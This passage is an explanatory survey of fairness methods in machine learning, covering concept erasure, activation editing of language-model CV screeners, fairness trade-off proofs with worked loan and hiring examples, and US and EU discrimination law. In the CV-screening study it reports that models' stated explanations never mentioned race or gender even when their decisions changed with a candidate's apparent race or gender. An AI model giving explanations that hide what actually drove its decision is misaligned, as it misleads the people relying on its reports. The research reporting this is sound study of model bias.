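The last column is the gap that would result if someone used the attacker's guesses as the decision. On new tweets, the attacker did even better on the first task, at 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, more weight on the adversary's error, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on the first task to 54.8%, but ten made the network impossible to train. No method removed the attributes completely. Attackers could recover them even from the training tweets, so the network had not merely memorised how to hide them there. Rare words seem to have been part of the reason the attributes stayed recoverable, since training adjusts the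 network's handling of them less often.

The networks in this experiment had a single layer and predate today's language models. Researchers have since developed methods that remove an attribute from a finished representation, the first of which were linear. INLP trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction in the representation that the classifier relies on, and repeats. LEACE makes the groups' averages equal in a single calculation, after which provably no linear classifier can predict the attribute better with the representation than without it.

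A representation can have the same average for each group and still reveal the protected attribute. Suppose one number in it is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so a straight line fitted to predict sex from this number is flat. But the number's square is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man, so it identifies sex perfectly.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match the groups' whole distributions as well as their averages. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes that several earlier nonlinear methods were meant to remove. Their method reduces every kind of statistical dependence on the attribute in stages and tracks how much useful information each stage removes.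 It removed less useful information from the representations of more capable language models.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress a representation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is independent of the attribute, the compressed version contains everything except the attribute. Real training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else about a person is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when this assumption is false, no method can remove the attribute completely and preserve everything else.

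These methods leave less information about the protected attribute for an attacker to find, but a developer still needs to test the result by training a new classifier to predict the attribute. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* warned that someone with a more powerful model than the one used to hide an attribute may be able to recover it.

### Editing a language model's activations

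Employers increasingly use language models to screen CVs. They could instruct a model not to discriminate, or someone with access to its internals could edit its activations, the numbers each layer computes from the text. Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared the two approaches in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

The researchers tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open ones, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Each model acted as a recruiter and decided whether to interview candidates. The researchers took 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

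When the prompts contained little other information, the warnings worked, and the open models' racial gaps stayed below about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap rose to 11 points for Mistral and to between 6 and 9 points for the commercial models. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

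Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed.

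To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks followed four steps:

1. Give the model artificial texts about people of different races or genders, and average its activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's and adjust for how much each activation normally varies. The result is a direction that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction.
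4. When the model reads a CV, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

For a single direction u of length 1, with midpoint b, an activation vector v becomes

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other −1, the midpoint is 1. A CV that starts at 2.5 and one that starts at −2 both end up at 1.

After editing, the gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. Mistral's 11-point gap almost disappeared. The edit also worked on CVs that had no name but mentioned a university alumni group. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are not Black. Editing reduced this preference to less than 2.5 points. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using names in artificial texts, so the edit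 evidently affected something more general than names.

Average interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, though the smallest model's score fell more.

| Model | MMLU score before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
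| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In the study, changing a name made much less difference to the edited models' decisions. The study did not test whether a new classifier could still recover race from the models' activations. The prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, and the tests covered only two races and two genders.

Newer audits suggest that the gaps depend heavily on the models and the questions. In a 2004 field experiment recounted in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under white-sounding and Black-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant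 racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to three points.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes higher scores for women as widespread, although one earlier study found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that the older models they tested were 14% more likely to hire women than men, but that most of those models, given the same CVs, recommended lower pay for women. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay gap.

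### Removing the bias but keeping the knowledge

Some tasks require a language model to use information about race or gender, such as recognising which names are common in a community. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) examined whether developers can remove stereotypes from a model without removing that information.

Researchers asked the model Gemma-2-9B to match names with races and genders, which tests knowledge, and to match occupations with races and genders, which tests stereotypes. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into separate features, switched off 100 features per layer, and repeated the tests. They measured bias by how far the answers for each occupation were from an even spread across groups.

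Switching off the features that most influenced the model's answers about race and names reduced racial stereotyping of occupations by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by only 2%. The equivalent change for gender reduced stereotyping by 6% and slightly improved accuracy. The stereotypes were therefore partly separate from the model's knowledge.

But the results depended heavily on the choice of features. When Shan and Mueller chose features that merely tended to be active when a race was present, one version cut accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced the bias. Another set, which met both criteria, increased racial bias by more than 95% in some cases. Even the successful edit made stereotyping worse for some occupations, including janitors and carpenters.

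They also asked the model what education each occupation requires and compared its answers with US employment statistics. Removing the most influential features increased the error by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Removing the features that correlated with education levels reduced the error by about 31%. An edit that works for one attribute may therefore not work for another.

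### What independence costs

Even a perfect method of removing an attribute would reduce accuracy if the groups really differ in the outcome. Zhao and Gordon prove that, for any yes-or-no prediction with statistical parity,

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof is short. Suppose 54% of a group would repay a loan but the bank lends to 70% of it. At least 16% of the group must then be mistakes. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its lending rate p and its base rate b. Under parity, p is the same for both groups, so the two errors add up to at least

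|p − b₀| + |p − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

In the loan example, 54% of the 100 people in the protected group and 86% of the 900 others would repay. If the bank knew exactly who would repay, it would make no mistakes without a parity requirement. With parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 32 percentage points.

| Lending rate in both groups | Mistakes in the protected group | Mistakes among everyone else | Total |
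|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | None | 288 good borrowers refused (32%) | 288 |
| 70% | 16 loans that default (16%) | 144 good borrowers refused (16%) | 160 |
| 86% | 32 loans that default (32%) | None | 32 |

A bank that wanted to make the fewest mistakes would choose the last row, because the protected group is so much smaller. Its overall error rate would be only 3.2%, but 32 of the 86 borrowers in the protected group would default.

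The loss of accuracy can be much smaller for a model that already makes many mistakes. In the Adult data, the base rates for women and men differ by 19.7 points, but an ordinary model's error rates for the two groups already added up to 27.5 points. Zhao and Gordon trained the model against an adversary and gave the adversary increasing weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Group gap |
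|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Most of the gap disappeared for less than one extra percentage point of error. Pushing harder cost another 3.5 points and achieved almost nothing.

A developer can avoid the theorem's limit by choosing a different fairness condition. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that requiring equal accuracy in each group still allows a perfect predictor, even when base rates differ. Such a predictor also has equal error rates across groups because it makes no errors. The theorem also measures errors against recorded outcomes, so someone who holds that "we're all equal" may see some of the apparent errors as corrections.

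### When the CVs themselves differ

A model that treats identical CVs alike can still recommend one group far more often than another, because women and men, or Black and white applicants, don't submit identical sets of CVs. Suppose an employer's model recommends everyone with at least five years of unbroken experience. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, 60 men and 35 women qualify, partly because more women have taken time off to care for children. The model passes an audit that changes only the names on CVs, because names don't affect its recommendations, but the rate at which it recommends men is 25 percentage points higher.

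An audit can even get the direction of bias wrong. If the model also gave women a small bonus, the audit would show a bias in their favour, even though the employer still interviewed far more men.

Testing a model on identical CVs under different names checks individual fairness only for people whose CVs are the same. It doesn't check whether the model gives too much weight to the difference between four and five years of experience. It also doesn't account for bias in the CVs themselves, which can arise if employers have promoted women more slowly than equally good men.

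Editing the model's activations to remove only the model's representation of the applicant's sex would leave the five-year rule in place. Removing everything related to sex would also remove some information about experience, which may matter for the job. To close the 25-point gap, the employer would have to give experience less weight for everyone or count it differently for women and men.

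## Is it better to use the protected attribute openly?

An employer that wants to hire women and men at the same rate can openly use each applicant's sex and set a lower cut-off score for women. It can also train a group-blind model to produce equal rates, which seems to judge everyone by a single standard. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that the blind model still treats people differently by sex, only indirectly, and makes worse choices as a result. They studied methods that use the protected attribute in training but not when the model decides, which is also how adversarial training usually works.

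### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired on experience alone. They generated data for 2,000 people, about half of them women, then trained models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11. A candidate with 9 years had about a 5% chance of being hired and one with 12 years about a 99% chance, so the company had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had never affected hiring, but women had longer hair on average.

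The researchers then trained a group-blind model with a method by Zafar and others, which reduces the correlation between a model's predictions and the protected attribute. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's because the model favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the company would have hired before, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

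A hiring model that isn't given applicants' gender can raise women's hiring rate relative to men's only through features that differ between women and men, such as hair length. Developers therefore have a reason to add such features even when they are irrelevant to the job, because the features make it easier to equalise the rates. Lipton and colleagues concede that few employers would knowingly give a model data on hair length.

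If the other features reveal every applicant's sex exactly, a powerful enough model can apply any rule it could apply with sex as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that receives the attribute directly.

### Why separate cut-offs choose better candidates

Suppose an employer has eight applicants and four jobs, and knows each applicant's chance of doing the job well. It wants to hire two men and two women.

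| Applicant | Sex | Hair | Chance of success | One cut-off: 70% | Cut-offs by sex: 80% for men, 60% for women | Cut-offs by hair: 90% for short, 50% for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | man | short | 90% | hire | hire | hire |
| Ben | man | short | 80% | hire | hire | reject |
| Chris | man | short | 70% | hire | reject | reject |
| David | man | long | 60% | reject | reject | hire |
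| Ruth | woman | short | 80% | hire | hire | reject |
| Sara | woman | long | 60% | reject | hire | hire |
| Tess | woman | long | 50% | reject | reject | hire |
| Una | woman | long | 30% | reject | reject | reject |
| Expected good hires | | | | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

With a single cut-off, the employer hires three men and one woman. With separate cut-offs for men and women, it hires two of each and makes only 0.1 fewer good hires on average. A group-blind rule must hire both Ben and Ruth or neither, because they have the same chance of success and the same hair length. If such a rule can use only a cut-off for each hair length, the only way to hire exactly two men and two women is the one in the last column, which rejects Ruth, the best woman, and hires Tess.

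The general argument is short. Once the employer has fixed how many people to hire from each group, the expected number of good hires is the sum of the chances of those it hires. It therefore does best to take the people with the highest chances in each group:

hire if P(success | features, group) ≥ t_group.

Any other rule with the same hiring rates replaces a stronger candidate with a weaker one from the same group. In the example, replacing Ruth with Tess reduces the number of good hires by 0.3, and replacing Ben with David reduces it by 0.2. Together, these account for the whole difference between 3.1 and 2.6. Lipton and colleagues prove that a group-blind model is never more accurate than separate cut-offs that produce the same rates, and is equally accurate only if it chooses the same people.

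Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, so no woman loses a job to a less promising woman. The employer can add a rule that guarantees a job to every woman it would have hired under the single cut-off.

Lipton and colleagues also explain how to find the cut-offs. They first accept everyone with a chance of success above 50%, then reverse the decisions that close the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Reversing the decision about someone with a 60% chance makes it right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2 correct decisions. For someone with a 90% chance, the loss is 0.8. In a protected group of 100 people, one more acceptance raises the group's acceptance rate by one percentage point, whereas one more rejection among 900 others lowers theirs by only 0.11 points. Accepting more people from the smaller group is therefore often the way to close the gap with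 the least loss of accuracy.

The proof assumes that the employer knows each person's true chance of success. In practice the employer has to estimate it, and the estimates may be poor for a group with few members in the data. Past prejudice may also have distorted the data.

### Tests on real data

Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had judged women and men good enough for admission at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The other features revealed little about sex. When a model used them to identify the woman in a pair of one woman and one man, it was right only 59% of the time.

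An ordinary model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. Zafar's method raised this to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. It also rejected 43 students whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women who resembled the male applicants in other ways. Many of the students it helped were men who resembled the female applicants.

Five is a small number among roughly 4,500 test applicants. Separate cut-offs were also only slightly better at the same accuracy, bringing women's admission rate to 78.3% of men's. Their main advantage was that they could go further, making the two rates almost equal with less than a 1% loss of accuracy.

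The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The next table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's rate. The cut-offs in the last column give the same accuracy as the group-blind model.

| Prediction | Protected attribute | Ordinary model | Group-blind model | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
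| Customer accepts a bank's offer | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The group-blind model did as well as the cut-offs only in the marketing data. The credit card comparison somewhat overstates the cut-offs' advantage, because Zafar's method performed unusually badly there. It lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%, so the cut-offs could lose a lot of accuracy and still match it.

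### Fair affirmative action

Separate cut-offs work well when each person has a single score. Dwork and colleagues had already proposed a more general method, which they call fair affirmative action. It requires statistical parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes it between groups. They point out that relaxing the condition between groups also makes sense when comparisons between them are less reliable than those within them.

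The method has three steps:

1. Match each member of the protected group with people outside it, keeping the average distance as small as possible. One member can have many partners, each with a certain weight. Similar members must have similar partners, and everyone outside the group must receive the same total weight.
2. Choose chances for the people outside the group that satisfy the Lipschitz condition and suit the bank best. The bank's costs now include the costs of treating the matched members in the same way.
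3. Give each member of the protected group the weighted average of their partners' chances.

Because everyone outside the group has the same total weight, the two groups' average chances must be equal.

In the two-cluster loan example, the protected group has 90 low-credit and 10 high-credit members, compared with 90 and 810 among everyone else. The ten high-credit members match with high-credit outsiders, at distance 0. Each low-credit member has one-ninth of their weight on low-credit outsiders and eight-ninths on high-credit ones. If the bank gives low-credit outsiders a 10% chance of a loan and high-credit outsiders 90%, a low-credit member of the protected group gets

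1/9 × 10% + 8/9 × 90% ≈ 81%.

The bank then approves 82% of each group.

The second step makes the bank count what the matches cost it. Suppose it earns $100 on an average high-credit loan and loses $200 on an average low-credit one. If it approves all 810 high-credit outsiders, it earns $81,000. It must also lend to the ten high-credit members of the protected group, who bring in $1,000, and to an average of 80 low-credit members, who cost it $16,000. The bank still makes $66,000 overall. But if the average low-credit loan lost more than $1,025, the bank would do better to lend to nobody, which also satisfies parity.

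Dwork and colleagues allow a version that ignores the bank's costs for the protected group. A bank might ask for this if it knows too little about the group to state its own preferences, or the law might require it because of past discrimination.

A regulator could instead require parity and drop all comparisons between individuals in different groups. The bank could then refuse the ten high-credit members of the protected group and approve 82 of the 90 low-credit ones, which is another self-fulfilling prophecy. Matching prevents this by giving the ten the same chance as high-credit applicants outside the group.

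The drawback is that the rule treats people with the same credit very differently. A low-credit person now has an 81% chance inside the protected group and a 10% chance outside it, although the distance between the two is 0. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on such violations. If a protected-group member's violation is the largest amount by which the rule breaks the condition between that member and any outsider, the group's average violation cannot exceed the average distance in the matching, which is 0.8 here. The actual average is 0.64, because the violation is 0.71 for the 90 low-credit members and zero for the other ten.

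The method also assumes that nobody outside the protected group needs protection. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to handle overlapping protected groups, such as women and Black applicants.

### Adjusting the similarity measure

Dwork and colleagues also suggest keeping the Lipschitz condition for everyone but changing the distances. A regulator would look for the distance measure closest to the original that makes the Earthmover distance between the groups small. The new measure would mainly change distances between people in different groups, so that the protected group's strongest members count as similar to the strongest people outside it. Some admissions offices already do something like this when they add points to disadvantaged students' SAT scores.

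In the loan example, the regulator could count every member of the protected group as one credit level higher. The 90 low-credit members would then rank with the high-credit outsiders, and the ten high-credit members would rank above everyone else. Since 90% of each group would be at the same level, the Earthmover distance would fall from 0.8 to 0.1. A bank that gave high-credit outsiders a 90% chance of a loan would have to give low-credit members of the protected group the same chance.

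With only two credit levels, this adjustment cannot produce exact parity, though finer scores allow smaller adjustments. To remove the last ten points, the regulator would have to either ignore credit or treat the protected group's ten best borrowers as equal to the worst borrowers outside it.

The next table compares the chances of getting a loan under each approach. The second row keeps the total number of loans the same as in the first.

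| Approach | Low credit, protected | High credit, protected | Low credit, others | High credit, others | Approval rate, protected / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 18% / 82% |
| Same chance for everyone | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% / 76% |
| Matching | 81% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 82% / 82% |
| Adjusted measure | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% / 82% |

Giving everyone the same chance satisfies parity and the original Lipschitz condition, but makes credit scores useless to the bank. Matching lets the bank keep using credit scores within each group, but treats people with equal credit differently if they belong to different groups. The adjusted measure satisfies the Lipschitz condition only because the regulator has redefined who is similar. Anyone who rejects the new distances will still see a gap of 80 points between people with equal credit.

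Both remedies also produce more defaults. If half of the low-credit borrowers would repay, matching adds 64 loans to the protected group, of which 32 would default. The adjusted measure adds 72, of which 36 would default.

### How much of both kinds of fairness can a rule keep?

A bank can also stop partway. Suppose it starts with the original rule and raises the chance of low-credit members of the protected group by r percentage points, leaving everyone else's unchanged. Two low-credit people from different groups are then r points apart, and the group gap is

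64 − 0.9r.

If r is 30, the gap falls from 64 points to 37. Each point taken off the gap adds about 1.1 points of unequal treatment between people with the same credit.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that try to combine individual and group fairness. The most common technique is to add two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ_G × group gap + λ_I × inconsistency between similar people.

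The developer chooses the weights λ_G and λ_I, which set the balance between the two aims. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that both kinds of fairness sometimes improve together. This can happen if the ordinary model treats similar people inconsistently for no good reason, since removing those inconsistencies may also help the disadvantaged group. Once they are gone, further gains in parity require treating similar people differently.

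Another technique changes only uncertain decisions. A bank might approve everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 60%, refuse everyone below 40%, and consider group membership only in between. Some people with equal scores still get different answers, but only where the bank had little reason to prefer either answer. But if the groups' scores are far apart, too few people may fall in the uncertain range to close the gap in approval rates.

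Benítez-Peña and colleagues accept Xu and Strohmer's conclusion that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible except in trivial cases. But they report a dissenting proposal by Li, Wu and Su, called accurate fairness, which ties the treatment of similar people to their true outcomes. On this view, some apparent conflicts come from biased data rather than mathematics. That may be right when the records understate a group's merits. But if the groups actually repay at different rates, even perfect predictions leave a gap between them.

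The evidence for combined methods is limited. Most of the experiments use the same three datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German credit, and only 56% of the works come with public code. Few measure how much computing their methods need. Most methods also require everyone's protected attribute during training, which many companies don't have. Developers get little guidance on choosing the weights, although the weights determine how much unequal treatment a model allows for each point of parity.

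### Is it fair to treat equal scores unequally?

Chris has a good complaint about separate cut-offs. He has a 70% chance of success but loses a job to Sara, who has a 60% chance, because he is a man. He may have done nothing to cause the gap between women and men, and the employer's more successful men lose nothing. In the loan example, low-credit outsiders fare worst under matching, and they are not the most privileged members of the majority.

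A group-blind model is open to the same complaint. It turns away Ben and hires David because David has long hair, even though David is less likely to succeed. Ruth can also complain, since the model was supposed to help women. An open cut-off at least gives Chris a rule he can see and challenge. Lipton and colleagues suggest that policymakers could debate such cut-offs more easily than the technical settings that control a group-blind model. Separate cut-offs also leave the predictions unchanged, whereas training for parity distorts them, so it is no longer clear what a score of 70% means.

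These replies show that an employer that is going to equalise outcomes should do so openly, but not that it should equalise them in the first place. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment may correct for past discrimination in some cases and be a form of discrimination in others. They mention Asian students in the United States, whom they describe as both over-represented in higher education and discriminated against there. A college that required parity would hold these students to a higher admissions standard.

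Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to reject a common argument against any open use of race, that decision-makers should ignore race now because a just society would. If people have long suffered because others treated them differently by race, ignoring race may leave the damage in place and might even block attempts to repair it.

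The same reasoning counts against requiring parity automatically. Even if a just society would have equal hiring rates, an employer should not necessarily impose them today. Fazelpour and Lipton recommend asking what caused a gap and who is responsible for correcting it. If women have less experience because this employer refused to promote them, the employer has a strong reason to count their experience differently. If the cause is a shortage of childcare, a lower cut-off may help some women without easing the shortage.

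### Would it be legal in the United States?

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits most US employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders face a further obstacle because they generally may not collect data on these attributes. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

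The legal status of group-blind models trained for parity is less clear. Much of the argument concerns Ricci v. DeStefano, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam, and white firefighters did better than others. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. Lipton and colleagues observe that group-blind training fits the ruling fairly well, because it resembles designing a fair test in advance rather than discarding the results afterwards.

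Justice Department lawyers took a much stricter view in June 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The lawyers argue that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer who trained a model to equalise hiring rates between races would break the law even if the model never received anyone's race.

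The opinion also narrows disparate impact itself. Its central claim is that the usual interpretation pushes employers to make decisions by race in order to avoid being sued. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading:

- an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose;
- applicants must prove that the particular practice caused the gap;
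- applicants must also identify an available alternative that would work equally well and cause a smaller gap.

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* lists aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores among the practices employers may use on these terms. The opinion also rejects the EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026).

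The opinion is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact liability. In April 2025, an executive order called for ending this liability wherever possible, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey (2025).

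Other agencies removed disparate impact liability from their rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) did so in December 2025 and the Department of Transportation (2026) in June 2026. The education and health departments followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices.

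None of this repeals Title VII, which has expressly included disparate impact since 1991. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts or overrule earlier decisions. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring their own claims and that state laws still apply. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in employment, lending and other fields, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

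The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers filed a lawsuit on 29 October challenging the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to remove or narrow three long-standing protections in its fair lending rules (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Under current federal policy, an employer with a large racial gap is therefore less likely to face action from federal agencies if it keeps a single cut-off, though its applicants or a state might still sue. If it deliberately closes the gap, even with a group-blind model, it risks a disparate-treatment claim.

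### What does European law allow?

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a bank used credit scores that excluded most members of a minority, it would have to justify them by that standard.

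The directive also lets countries adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race, and EU law has similar provisions for sex. But such measures have limits. In Abrahamsson (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman as professor ahead of a better-qualified man. An employer that used a lower cut-off to hire Sara ahead of Chris would face a similar objection.

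Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The study identifies data protection law as the other main legal tool against discrimination by algorithms. But data protection law can also make discrimination harder to find, because the EU normally restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion and health but not sex.

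The EU's AI Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, who need such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It describes bias detection and correction as "a substantial public interest". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems.

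The exception is narrow. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that providers of high-risk systems may use the data only when strictly necessary, and only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also limit its reuse, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. DLA Piper notes that a provider has to meet all of these safeguards.

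These conditions suit a developer who uses data on race to test a model or to train a group-blind one, and then deletes the data. They are a poor fit for separate cut-offs, because the bank would need to know every new applicant's race for as long as it kept the policy. Even if the bank is allowed to process the data, discrimination law still determines whether it may treat applicants differently because of their race.
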